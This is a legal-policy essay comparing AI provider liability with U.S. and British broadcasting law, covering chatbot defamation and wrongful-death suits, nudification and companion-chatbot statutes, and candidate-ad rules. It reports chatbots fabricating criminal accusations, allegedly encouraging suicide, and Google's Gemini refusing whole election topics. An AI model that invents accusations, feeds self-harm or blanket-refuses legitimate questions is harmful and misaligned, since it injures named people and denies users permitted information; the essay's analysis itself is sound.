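The largest American case still open is *Starbuck v. Google*. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says Google's AI products called him a child rapist, linked him to a white supremacist and offered arguments for executing him. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the suit in July 2026. Starbuck also says the chatbot told him Google had deliberately biased it against him. The judge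 called this theory "sensational" but would not rule it out before the parties had exchanged evidence.

That reading puts a lot of trust in a chatbot's account of itself. A model that generates a false criminal record can just as easily generate a false confession about its own training, and Google's internal records would be far better evidence. According to the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the ruling only lets the case continue, and Delaware's rules make it unusually easy to get that far.

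Few such suits have been filed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counted the eighth and ninth in American courts in June. Both allege that an AI summary overstated the accusations in real documents, which is subtler than inventing them, and a filter that checks whether a source exists would pass both summaries. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* reports that most AI defamation cases have ended in dismissal or a quiet settlement, often without a ruling on the main questions.

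### Suits over deaths and violence

The second group of cases treats the chatbot as a defective product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the company, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking with a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue against all the defendants, according to *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability* by the Center for Humane Technology, which supported the mother's side. The judge was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI settled before a jury heard the case, Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. In October 2026 the company declared bankruptcy after poor revenue and several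 lawsuits, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

OpenAI faces many more of these suits. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, allege that ChatGPT coached him to kill himself. One of their claims is strict product liability, under which a company pays for injuries from its defective product even if the company was not careless. The parents argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. This theory helps them because they do not have to show that anyone at OpenAI knew about a particular message.

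OpenAI responded that Raine had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). A jury could count those referrals in OpenAI's favor, or treat them as evidence that ChatGPT repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation anyway. If a statute required only that a chatbot refer suicidal users to a helpline, OpenAI could cite the referrals as proof that it had complied.

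In February 2026 a California court grouped twelve of the ChatGPT cases, according to the National Law Review. More have followed, including one from the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. No jury appears to have decided such a case.

The grouping covers only some of the litigation. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. A state case concerns her death, and a federal case concerns his. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to put the federal case on hold for the state one, as Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports. Two courts may therefore judge the same product by different standards. In Florida, a woman is suing OpenAI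 over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

One judge has gone further and restricted who may use the product. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco court that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had already suspended his account. The judge ordered the company to keep it blocked and give his chat logs to her lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. An order like this requires little filtering, because it names one account and the company does not have to judge any answer.

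State governments have sued on different grounds. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but largely identical complaints against OpenAI. The main charge is deception, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states say OpenAI told parents and others its products were safe while those products encouraged suicide, gave dangerous medical advice and reinforced delusions. Florida had sued in June over similar concerns, and Texas followed later in October, according to International Business Times UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children* (2026).

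If that theory succeeds, a provider will answer for the screening it advertised. A provider could then lower its legal risk by promising less, without making anything safer. A screening duty could prevent that by requiring the provider to publish what it screens for and how well the screening works.

### Laws that name what a provider must stop

Lawsuits come after the harm, and courts decide each one on its own facts. A few statutes instead specify content in advance. The most relevant are Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, California's companion-chatbot law (SB 243), the federal Take It Down Act, the EU's AI Act, the UK's Online Safety Act, and China's 2023 measures on generative AI.

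| Law | Who must comply | What they must prevent, remove or label | At which point | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota nudification ban | Anyone who owns or controls a website, app, software or other service | Realistic images that expose an identifiable person's intimate parts | Before the user gets the image | Up to $500,000 for each access, download or use; victims can also sue |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Suicide and self-harm content; for known minors, also sexually explicit images and encouragement of sexual conduct | During use, under a published protocol | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more |
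| Take It Down Act | Websites and apps that mainly host users' content | Intimate images, real or AI-made, published without consent | Within 48 hours of a valid request | Federal Trade Commission fines; prison for people who knowingly publish the images |
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers | Harmful manipulation and exploitation of vulnerable people; unlabelled AI-made content | Before sale for the bans; as the system produces content for machine-readable marks | Up to €35 million or 7% of world turnover for the bans; €15 million or 3% for labelling |
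| UK Online Safety Act | Services where users share content, search services and pornography sites | Illegal content, and content harmful to children | Risk assessment in advance, then controls during use | Up to £18 million or 10% of world revenue |
| China's 2023 measures | Anyone offering generative AI to the public in China | A long list that includes subversion, obscenity and false information | Before release for services that could sway public opinion; during use for all | Warnings, correction orders, suspension, and penalties under other laws |

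The Minnesota Legislature's *Prohibition on Nudification Technology*, in force since August 1, 2026, is the strictest of the American laws. It forbids a company to "allow" a user to make such an image. It makes no exception for a company that tried hard to prevent it, so in effect it requires a filter that never fails. It also makes no exception for images of people who consented. It exempts only tools that require real technical skill from the user, such as conventional photo editors.

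Legislators had strong reasons for this. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) recounts that three women told a committee that a man they had trusted had made sexual images of them and dozens of others. Legislators also received an estimate at the committee stage that a new image-editing tool on a social media site had made 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. The office's press release identifies the tool as Grok. Only one legislator voted against the bill. Evidence in the same memorandum indicates that more than half of victims do not know who made the images, so penalties on users alone would miss many cases. The bill therefore satisfies Kraakman's first condition for a gatekeeper duty better than most AI bills do.

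xAI sued days before the law took effect. It calculated that 100,000 unlawful images could cost a business $50 billion, as TechSpot reports. In the terms of the earlier arithmetic, a company earning one cent per image would break even only if fewer than one image in 50 million led to the full penalty. xAI also said that it would suspend features for users in Minnesota, according to MPR News (2026), which is the response the arithmetic predicts. The state answered that xAI could simply adjust its tool.

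xAI complained that the law could cover harmless pictures of shirtless men and people in swimwear. Part of the dispute comes from the definition of "intimate part", which the legislature borrowed from the state's criminal law on sexual offences. That definition includes the inner thigh and the buttocks, which makes sense in a law about touching people. Applied to pictures, it could cover an image of someone in a swimsuit if the original photo showed them in trousers. Drafters who borrow a definition should first test it on some ordinary images.

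In September a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He relied on the public interest and on xAI's failure to show irreparable harm. He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). The company's delay of nearly three months before suing counted against it, according to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). xAI gave notice that it would appeal.

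California took a softer approach in SB 243, in force since January 2026. An operator may not run a companion chatbot unless it has a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. One bad answer does not by itself prove that the operator had no protocol, so an operator can miss some harm without breaking the law, which Minnesota's law does not allow. But a poor protocol may also satisfy SB 243, since the law sets few requirements for how well it must work. The law excludes chatbots used only for customer service, so it would not cover the pharmacy chain's chatbot even if a customer mentioned suicide. New York has a similar law, and Washington and Oregon passed their own in 2026.

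The Take It Down Act applies after publication, so it would not have stopped Grok from making any images. It puts the duty to remove an image on the site that hosts it, which may have no connection with the company whose model made the image. A provider whose chatbot shows an image only to the user who asked for it will usually fall outside that duty.

The UK's law had a similar gap. It covered a chatbot if users shared its output with each other or if it searched the web, but not necessarily one used only in one-to-one conversations. In early 2026 the regulator, Ofcom, investigated X over sexual images generated by Grok, but said it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. That February the government promised to bring all chatbots under the duties on illegal content.

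The EU's original bans concern what a system does to people, such as manipulating them into serious harm, more than particular words or pictures. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to add a ban on systems that make sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material. They also agreed to give providers of systems already on the market until December 2026 to start marking the output. Both the British and European rules were changing during the year, so anyone copying them should work from the latest consolidated text.

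China's measures go furthest. They hold a provider responsible as the content's producer, so it cannot defend itself by saying that a user requested the content. If it finds illegal content, it must stop generating it, delete it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter to the authorities. A national standard also sets numerical pass marks for testing. The banned categories include threats to "national unity", a term vague enough to encourage over-blocking. The same responsibility clause would work quite differently if the list of banned categories were short and precise.

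### How a provider's position differs from a station's

WJFW's manager could read the campaign's letter and replay the finished "hoax" ad. Nobody at OpenAI had read the sentence about Mark Walters when it appeared on Riehl's screen, although the company's own system had written it at Riehl's request.

So the provider can't blame the words on someone else as easily as a station can, because no sponsor wrote the answer and the company chose how to train the model and how cautious to make it. It has a better excuse than the station for not knowing what a particular answer contained, but that ignorance helps it much more in a defamation suit than in a product liability suit, which examines the design. The death cases may therefore shape screening more than the libel cases.

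Chatbot users also help produce what they see, unlike broadcast viewers. A user may work for an hour to get an answer that the model was trained to refuse, and Minnesota holds the company liable even then. A drafter who thinks that too harsh could excuse a provider when a user has deliberately defeated a reasonable safeguard, though the parties would then argue about whether the safeguard was reasonable.

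A warning letter is harder for an AI provider to act on than for a station. A station can stop an ad by pulling it, but a model may repeat a false answer in different words after the provider deletes it. The provider can block the subject's name, as ChatGPT's seems to have done for Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a convicted criminal. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it began to write his name. This stopped the libel, but it also stopped ChatGPT from answering questions about anyone else called Brian Hood.

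Audience size differs too. Walters lost partly because the only person who read the false answer did not believe it, while an attack ad can reach a whole state in an evening. A summary at the top of a search page is more like the ad, since everyone who looks up the person's name may see it.

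## Deciding what the gatekeeper may not block: candidate broadcasts

Laws such as Minnesota's ban on nudification tools list what a company must stop. Broadcasting law also forbids stations from blocking a broadcast by a candidate for public office because of its content. Congress wrote that rule in 1927 but did not say who would be liable if a candidate libelled somebody. Stations, courts and regulators argued about this for the next 32 years.

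### A ban on censorship with nothing about liability

The Senate's version of the 1927 Act protected stations from civil and criminal liability for "any uncensored utterances" by candidates. The committee that reconciled the House and Senate bills removed that protection without explanation but kept the ban on censorship. A station that gave one candidate airtime therefore had to give rivals the same and could not censor any of them. Nobody knew whether the station could be sued for what they said.

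A Nebraska case tested this first. On August 11, 1930, the evening before the state's primary, Richard Wood spoke on station KFAB in support of a US Senate candidate. He called the attorney general, C. A. Sorensen, who was running for re-election, "an irreligious libertine, a mad man and a fool", and accused him of a gambling racket. The station's equipment could have cut Wood off instantly, but the announcer in the studio was not paying attention. The next afternoon KFAB told listeners four times that it did not endorse the speech. Sorensen sued Wood and the station for $100,000. The jury awarded him one dollar from Wood and nothing from KFAB.

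In *Sorensen v. Wood* (1932), the Nebraska Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It held that the ban on censorship stopped a station only from cutting words for their "political and partisan trend". KFAB could have cut the libel, so it was liable for broadcasting it. Taking care was no defense, because the court treated a station like a newspaper, which publishes at its own risk. The parties settled before the US Supreme Court could rule.

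The decision gave stations a strong reason to edit. Later in 1932, the trade magazine Broadcasting (1932) reported that stations were enforcing "rigid rules" on political talks during the campaign because they feared libel suits. This is thin evidence, since the magazine was reporting its own industry's worries, but the behavior it described matches what the earlier over-blocking calculation predicts.

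The FCC took the opposite view in 1948, in a case about a Port Huron, Michigan, station that had kept a candidate's talk off the air for fear of libel. The commission said that stations could not remove libel from a candidate's speech. It added that federal law must therefore protect them from state libel suits, but only two of the five commissioners expressly supported that part. The FCC's chairman told a House committee that he did not think the decision clarified matters for the industry. By 1958 the agency was saying only that stations "might be absolved". During those years, stations risked trouble with the FCC if they cut libel from a candidate's script and a lawsuit if they aired it.

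### Townley's speech and the Supreme Court's answer

In 1956 A. C. Townley ran for the US Senate in North Dakota. Two rivals had already spoken on WDAY, so the station had to give him time too. He used it to accuse them of conspiring with the Farmers Union to "establish a Communist Farmers Union Soviet right here in North Dakota". WDAY aired the speech uncut. The union sued Townley and the station, and the North Dakota courts dismissed the claim against the station.

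In *Farmers Union v. WDAY* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the union's argument that WDAY could have removed the accusation. Justice Hugo Black began with the ordinary meaning of "censorship", which covers examining speech to keep out anything objectionable, including libel, but most of his reasons were practical. It is rarely clear whether a statement is defamatory, and even harder to tell whether the speaker has a legal defense such as truth. A station would have to decide in the middle of a campaign, often without enough information. If it were liable for mistakes, it might cut anything even faintly objectionable. A station that disliked a candidate could cut his best arguments and call them libel. No court could correct the decision before election day, so candidates would learn to avoid controversial subjects.

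The Court gave no figures for this, but later cases support much of it. In the Wisconsin and Utah disputes over edited clips, lawyers disagreed about whether an obvious splice changed the meaning. The judge in Eric Hovde's case ruled more than three months after the election.

The justices split five to four on liability. Black called it "unconscionable" to make a station pay for doing what federal law required. The union argued that stations could protect themselves by buying insurance or by refusing airtime to every candidate, which Section 315 then allowed. Black answered that the Court had no way of knowing whether stations could get such insurance or what it would cost. They would probably have to absorb the premiums, since the statute did not let them charge candidates more than other customers for comparable time. Refusing every candidate would keep a station safe, but it would defeat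 the section's purpose of putting political debate on the air.

The legislative history gave Black weaker support, because Congress had removed the immunity he was reading into the statute. He replied that Congress had also repeatedly declined to let stations cut libel, and that it had amended Section 315 since 1948 without overriding the FCC's view.

Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the four dissenters, thought that legislatures or state courts should correct any unfairness to stations. In his view, federal law should displace state law only when Congress has clearly said so or when nobody could obey both. WDAY could obey both by airing the speech and paying the damages, since libel law made political broadcasts less profitable but did not forbid them. Frankfurter also doubted that stations were in much danger, because about forty states had already given them some protection by statute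 and no state court had held a station liable after finding that it could not censor.

Frankfurter probably gave the better account of what Congress did, but Black's rule was better. The drafter of a new law does not have to choose between them, because the clause that forbids a company to block something can also state whether the company is liable for what it lets through and whether any protection from liability overrides state law.

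### Who bears the loss

After the decision, the Farmers Union could sue only Townley. This is a real drawback, because a candidate may have little money, and far fewer people would have heard Townley without the station's transmitter. As Frankfurter pointed out, the immunity also meant that a person whose livelihood suffered could not recover damages from the company that had spread the accusation. The union had no right to reply on air either, because Section 315 gives equal opportunities only to rival candidates.

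The arrangement is easier to defend because everyone knows who the speaker is. Under the United States Code, a federal candidate who attacks a rival on television gets the station's lowest advertising rate only if the ad ends with the candidate's picture and a printed statement of approval, both shown for at least four seconds. The station must also keep a public record of political ad requests, including the names of the people behind them, for at least two years. A person who feels defamed can therefore find out whom to sue, though a public figure who sues the candidate must still prove actual malice to win.

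### The duty to give candidates time

*WDAY* left stations free to refuse every candidate. The Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971 removed that option for federal races by adding Section 312(a)(7), which lets the FCC revoke a station's licence for wilful or repeated failure to give federal candidates reasonable access. The law firm Lerman Senter's *Guide to Political Broadcasting Rules* (2026) explains that the duty does not cover state and local races. A station can turn away every candidate for sheriff, but if it sells time to one of them, it cannot edit the ad and must offer the others equal opportunities.

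The Supreme Court interpreted the access duty in *CBS v. FCC* (1981). In October 1979 President Carter's campaign asked the three big television networks for half an hour in early December to show a film about his record. CBS offered two five-minute slots. ABC and NBC said it was too early to sell political time. The FCC ruled against the networks by four votes to three, and the Supreme Court upheld the ruling by six to three. Once a campaign has begun, broadcasters must consider each request on its merits rather than apply a blanket policy. They may take into account how much time they have already sold the candidate, how much the request would disrupt their schedule, and how many rivals might ask for the same. The FCC can overrule them on whether the campaign has begun.

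Stations keep some control over scheduling. According to Lerman Senter, a federal candidate is entitled to ads at all times of day but cannot insist on a particular slot, and a station may keep political ads out of its news programmes. *Becker v. FCC* (1996) tested whether a station could use scheduling to deal with content it found objectionable.

Daniel Becker, who ran for Congress in Georgia in 1992, bought television ads that showed aborted foetuses, and viewers complained. When he asked the Atlanta station WAGA to run a half-hour programme on a Sunday afternoon, it offered him only the hours between midnight and 6 a.m. The FCC found that the ads were not indecent but decided that a station could, in good faith, move such material to hours when few children were watching. A federal appeals court overturned that decision. It reasoned that a candidate might well censor himself if showing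 the images meant losing the afternoon audience, and that a rival with milder ads would get the better hours.

That result was bad for parents, since the court gave stations little room to protect young children. But it kept the no-censorship rule from becoming a rule in name only. A drafter who forbids an AI company to block something should expect the same sort of evasion. The company could answer slowly or briefly, or bury the answer under warnings.

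There are few exceptions. According to Broadcast Law Blog, a station may reject a candidate's ad if airing it would break federal criminal law, and possibly if it contains a false emergency alert. When the pornographer Larry Flynt talked about putting explicit sex in presidential campaign ads in the early 1980s, FCC staff concluded that stations could refuse them, because broadcasting obscenity is a crime.

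### Who counts as a candidate

The more protection a category of speech has, the more people want their speech to qualify. Broadcasting law mostly decides what qualifies with tests that do not depend on anyone's opinion of the speaker. Lerman Senter's guide says that a candidate must normally announce, be eligible for the office, and either qualify for the ballot or make a "substantial showing" of a genuine write-in campaign. The candidate's voice or picture must also be identifiable in the broadcast. A car dealer who runs for office and appears in his own dealership's ads is "using" the station, even if the ads are only about trucks. Genuine news programmes have been exempt since 1959, though the FCC's 2026 guidance on talk shows has raised doubts about the exemption's scope.

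The category of candidate ads is harder to police when other organisations help pay for them. In a request to the FCC, the campaign group End Citizens United (2024) complained that stations were giving cheap rates and no-censorship protection to ads that other organisations had mostly paid for. It proposed requiring a candidate's own committee to fund at least half of an ad.

The Supreme Court has since allowed parties to coordinate their spending with candidates. LexBlog's *More Political Ads at Lowest Unit Rates* (2026) reports that FCC staff then told stations to give those coordinated ads the lowest rates, but that nobody has decided whether stations may censor them. Whether a station can be liable for the ads depends on that decision, so stations in the 2026 campaign were accepting them without knowing if they could be held liable. The rates are also in dispute. The Supreme Court suspended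 an appeals court ruling that had ordered the FCC to review its staff's decision, according to Law360's *High Court Puts 4th Circ. Political Ad Rate Ruling On Ice*.

Whether a speaker is a candidate can also be disputed when the speaker is very well known. In September 2026 the government paid for television spots promoting President Trump, one of them a copy of an ad from his 2024 campaign. Public Citizen's *Complaint Against Broadcasters Airing President Donald Trump's Campaign Commercials* (2026) argued that he was not running for office, so stations were free to refuse the spots. That seems right, but Public Citizen also suggested that stations may be liable for airing any ad that violates federal law, which is broader than the exception for federal crimes that Broadcast Law Blog describes.

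### A different choice in Britain

British law lets broadcasters do what the American court stopped WAGA from doing. British parties cannot buy television ads, but they get free slots for election broadcasts if they put up enough candidates. Broadcasters must also keep offensive material off the air.

In 2001 the ProLife Alliance, an anti-abortion party, qualified for one broadcast in Wales. Its film showed the remains of aborted foetuses at length. The BBC and the commercial channels refused to show it on grounds of taste and decency. They accepted a later version that kept the spoken description but replaced the pictures with a blank screen and the word "censored". The Court of Appeal ruled for the party. In 2003 the House of Lords, then the highest court, reversed that ruling by four to one and held that the broadcasters had applied the taste and decency standard properly. Lord Scott dissented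 because he thought voters in a mature democracy should be able to see what a lawful party wanted to show them.

The two systems give the gatekeeper different roles. The British one relies on broadcasters' judgement and on courts to review it. In this case the party could still make its argument in words, but the final ruling came almost two years after the election, so Black was right about the delay. An AI rule on the British model would need a gatekeeper that all parties more or less trusted. It would also need a standard narrower than "offensive", because an AI company makes far more decisions than the BBC and almost nobody sees most of them.

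### AI-made ads that stations cannot refuse

The no-censorship rule came under new strain in 2026, when candidates began using AI to fabricate footage of their opponents speaking. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes an ad from Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas that shows his opponent, James Talarico, defacing a Bible with crayon and saying that God was "non-binary". In Pennsylvania, an ad from Stacy Garrity's campaign for governor has an AI version of Josh Shapiro say that he fast-tracked data centres right after they gave him $5 million in political contributions. If a campaign buys broadcast time for such an ad and the paying candidate appears in it, stations must run it unaltered.

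A super PAC's ad can look just like a candidate's, but a station may refuse it. One group's ad showed the Michigan Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed at a board game with a card reading "Death to America". When an AI-made ad attacked Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee, her lawyer threatened to sue the group that had bought it. Axios' *Sen. Blackburn fights AI-generated attack ad* (2026) reports that, according to her campaign, Comcast and Viamedia took the ad down. Talarico could not have got a Paxton ad taken off broadcast television by threatening to sue.

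These ads multiplied quickly. In May, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 33 ads made or altered with AI, worth about $20 million. By early September it had found at least 164, worth just under $80 million, and 69% of them did not disclose the use of AI, according to its report *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Solender reports that the project's October count was 220 ads, worth $137 million. The counts combine broadcast ads with streaming and online ads, and include ads from groups other than candidates, so they do not show how many AI ads stations could not legally refuse.

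No federal law deals specifically with these ads. Solender counts four states that prohibit some political deepfakes and 27 more that require a label. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, adds that some states, including Montana and Virginia, let people sue over unauthorised AI versions of themselves. In most states the depicted candidate can sue whoever paid for the ad. Courts have overturned the laws in California and Hawaii for not exempting satire.

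States differ in how they protect a station that has to air such an ad. *With Election Season in Full Swing, Many States Legislate on Deepfakes* (2024), by the law firm Brooks Pierce, describes several solutions as of May 2024.

| State | When a station escapes liability for a deepfake in an ad |
|---|---|
| Idaho, Alabama | The ad is one that Section 315 forbids it to censor |
| Wisconsin | Always, unless the station is itself the committee responsible for the ad |
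| Mississippi | Someone paid it to broadcast the ad |
| New Mexico | Someone paid it, and it had given its advertisers a policy requiring AI labels |
| New York | It made a good-faith effort to establish that the ad was not a deepfake |

The Idaho and Alabama clause is the tidiest because it removes liability exactly where federal law removes the power to refuse an ad. Wisconsin's goes further and gives a station no reason under that law to check a super PAC's ad either. New York's makes little sense for candidates' ads, because a station that makes the effort and finds a deepfake still has to air it. In *Political Advertising Refresher, PB-19 Forms & Vermont's New Synthetic Media Disclosure Law*, the Vermont Association of Broadcasters describes how hard it worked to get such a protection into its state's law.

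Where a state has no exemption, a station fined over a candidate's ad would have a strong defense under *WDAY*. The Court held that Section 315 overrides state libel law, and a state deepfake fine creates the same conflict. But the station would have to go to court to raise that defense, and some would decide that one campaign ad isn't worth the expense.

Labeling a candidate's ad leaves the candidate's words alone, but it may still conflict with a station's duty to run political ads unaltered. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the FCC proposed in 2024 that stations ask political advertisers whether an ad contained AI-generated content and, if it did, announce that immediately before or during the ad. The free-speech group FIRE (2024) objected that this would put stations in a dilemma because of that duty, and that opponents would manipulate the complaint process. The FCC never adopted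 the proposal. The dilemma is milder if the station only repeats what the candidate tells it, but becomes serious if the station has to decide for itself whether to label an ad whose sponsor denies using AI.

Penalties for the candidate avoid the conflict, but they can be slow. OPB (2026), Oregon's public broadcaster, reported in July 2026 that the state was investigating a congressional candidate named Lockwood over his use of AI. He had already lost his primary in May. He faced a fine of up to $10,000 if a court found he had broken the law.

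The no-censorship rule covers broadcast stations and local cable systems, but not cable networks or online distribution, according to Broadcast Law Blog. A streaming service can therefore refuse the Paxton ad, and the Nevada Broadcasters Association warns that it may be liable if it runs the ad. AI providers are now in roughly the same position, and nothing in Section 315 obliges them to help a candidate.

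### Which users of AI have a comparable claim

OpenAI used that freedom in January 2024. Dean Phillips, a Minnesota congressman, was challenging President Biden for the Democratic nomination. A super PAC supporting him hired a start-up called Delphi to build Dean.Bot, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology and talked to voters in Phillips's voice. Users saw a notice that the bot was an AI. OpenAI's rules barred political campaigning and impersonating people without their consent. OpenAI suspended Delphi's account days before the New Hampshire primary, and Delphi took the bot down.

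A copy of the no-censorship rule would not have protected Dean.Bot, even though the case resembles a station pulling a candidate off the air just before a vote. The bot belonged to a super PAC, so in broadcasting terms it was a third-party ad, which a station may refuse. Phillips was also not the speaker in the way that Townley was, because he had not written the bot's answers and no one in his campaign saw them before voters did. A rule that protected such a bot would also have to protect words that the candidate might later disown.

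The super PAC also had an alternative. It had asked Delphi to switch to open-source technology, which OpenAI could not have shut off. Campaigns can choose among many models for writing speeches or making videos, so their case for a legal right to use a particular one is fairly weak. If a video tool refuses to make a fake video of Talarico, Paxton's campaign can still attack Talarico's record in other ways. Stations cannot stop an ad that uses the fake video, so a right to have the tool make it would also remove one of the few points at which a company can stop the ad.

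People have a stronger claim when they ask a model to convey existing words. Suppose a candidate for Congress gives a speech accusing her opponent of taking bribes, and her campaign asks a model to translate it into Spanish or caption it for deaf viewers. If the model refuses, or softens "bribes" to "donations", Spanish-speaking or deaf voters don't get the same speech as everyone else. The provider is then censoring a candidate, which the Supreme Court said WDAY could not do, and it has less reason to, because the speech is already public. A voter who wants to understand the original has as strong a claim as the campaign.

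A short rule for this case could bar providers of translation, transcription or captioning from refusing or altering a candidate's public statement because of its political content, and protect them from liability for reproducing it faithfully. If the candidate said "donations" and the model translated it as "bribes", the protection would not apply, because the candidate did not make that accusation. The rule would also need an exception for crimes, like the one in the broadcast rule, and a test that software can apply to decide who counts as a candidate. A published list of people who have qualified for the ballot would do for most purposes, though it would miss some write-in candidates.

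Voters who only want information about an election are harder to provide for. In 2024 Google had its Gemini chatbot decline many questions about elections and point users to its search engine. This is the option the Farmers Union recommended to stations, which could avoid the risk by refusing every candidate. The harm was smaller than it would have been in 1956, because users could run the search themselves, but it grows as more people rely on chatbots instead of search engines. The reasonable access cases suggest a modest duty, under which a provider could limit how it answers such questions but could not refuse the whole subject during a campaign.

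### Immunity when there is nobody else to sue

The immunity in *WDAY* worked because it left someone responsible. The Farmers Union lost its claim against the station but kept its claim against Townley. With the translated speech, the opponent can likewise sue the candidate who made the accusation. A campaign is also responsible for its AI-made ad, because it chose to publish the ad.

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot whether a candidate for mayor has a criminal record, and the chatbot invents one. The voter asked in good faith, and no source made the accusation. If the law copied *WDAY* and gave the provider immunity because it had to answer questions about elections, the candidate would have nobody to sue, whereas the rule in *WDAY* was about who pays.

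Leaving the provider fully liable raises a version of Black's objection, because the law would require the company to speak and then punish it for what it said. The objection is weaker here than it was for WDAY, which had to air Townley's exact words, because a provider that must answer a question can still choose how to answer it. It can quote court records, link to them, or tell the voter that it found no record of a conviction. So the law can fairly require providers to answer and still hold them liable, as long as it does not dictate the wording.

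A provider still cannot read every answer before it goes out. If it were strictly liable for each mistake, it would do the legal minimum and answer every question about a candidate with a link to the county clerk. One way to prevent that is to protect the provider from damages for a first false answer if it used reasonable checks, but make it liable if it fails to fix the error after the candidate reports it. The candidate would then bear the loss from the first answer, as the Farmers Union might have if Townley had no money. Unlike the union, the candidate could get the false statement corrected, perhaps before the vote.

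A campaign's own chatbot falls between these cases. If Phillips's campaign had run Dean.Bot and the bot had generated a false claim that Biden committed a crime, the campaign would have been the obvious defendant, because it put the bot in front of voters under its candidate's name. Whether the provider should share the liability depends on what it could control. A provider that may suspend the bot, as OpenAI did, has the same power to refuse speech that made the stations in *Felix* answerable for Meade's speeches. If the law takes that power away, it should require the campaign to accept responsibility in writing for the bot's answers before launch, so that an injured person has somebody to sue.

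## Deciding whether to require balance: the fairness doctrine and its effects

Candidates are a small part of public debate. Others who wanted to be heard on a disputed subject, from opponents of nuclear power to motorcyclists, could rely only on the fairness doctrine, which the FCC applied from 1949 to 1987. Its history is relevant to anyone considering whether to make AI systems give both sides of an argument. People still disagree about its effects, largely because much of its influence came through phone calls and lawyers' letters that never reached the FCC.

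### Two duties and a right of reply

The fairness doctrine gave stations two duties. The coverage duty required a station to spend a reasonable share of its airtime on controversial issues of public importance. The balance duty required a station that aired one view on such an issue to give contrasting views a reasonable opportunity to be heard.

As Rowan (1984) explains in *Broadcast Fairness*, both duties left the station a lot of discretion. It chose the issues, the speakers and the format. It did not have to give each side equal time or balance any single programme, as long as its programming as a whole was balanced. But it had to look for opponents rather than wait for them to call, and put them on for free if nobody would pay for their airtime.

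A 1963 FCC decision called *Cullman* created the obligation to give free time, which made some ads expensive to accept. In the early 1980s, four St. Louis radio stations that had run a power company's ads for nuclear energy agreed to give its opponents about one free spot for every four the company had bought, so the stations would be paid for about four of every five of these spots.

The narrower personal attack rule applied when a station aired an attack on someone's honesty, character or integrity while discussing a controversial issue. The station had to notify that person, supply a transcript or summary, and offer a chance to respond. The rule exempted newscasts, as well as attacks on candidates and foreign public figures. Rowan notes that the FCC never defined "personal attack" precisely and that some of its rulings look inconsistent.

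### What a complainant had to prove

The FCC relied on complaints to enforce the fairness doctrine and did not monitor stations for fairness. A dissatisfied viewer had to complain to the station first and could then write to the FCC, giving the station's name, the date of the broadcast, a summary of its content, and reasons for thinking the issue both controversial and important. The complainant also needed evidence that the station had not presented the other side elsewhere in its programming.

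Most people could not meet that last requirement. The FCC imposed it so that stations would not have to produce recordings of everything they had aired in response to a vague accusation. But it also refused to help complainants get those recordings. In 1973 the Wilderness Society objected to ads on ABC that favoured one way of cutting timber. The FCC rejected the complaint because the society could not prove that ABC had failed to air the opposing case, and ABC did not have to say whether it had. A complainant's only other option was to monitor the station for weeks.

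If a complaint met these requirements, the FCC asked the station to reply. The FCC then considered only whether the station had acted reasonably and in good faith. If the station had not, the usual remedy was more programming.

Rowan follows one complaint through the whole process. In September 1979 CBS broadcast a ten-minute report on motorcycle safety. Abate, a motorcyclists' organization, thought the report was unfair to opponents of compulsory helmets. It wrote to CBS four days later and complained to the FCC the following January. It sent in a transcript, press cuttings and letters of support, and turned down an offer to tape a 45-second reply that CBS might not use. The FCC asked CBS for its response almost a year after the broadcast and took another seven months to rule. It counted 30 seconds in favour of helmets and 15 against, and concluded that it could not call CBS unreasonable.

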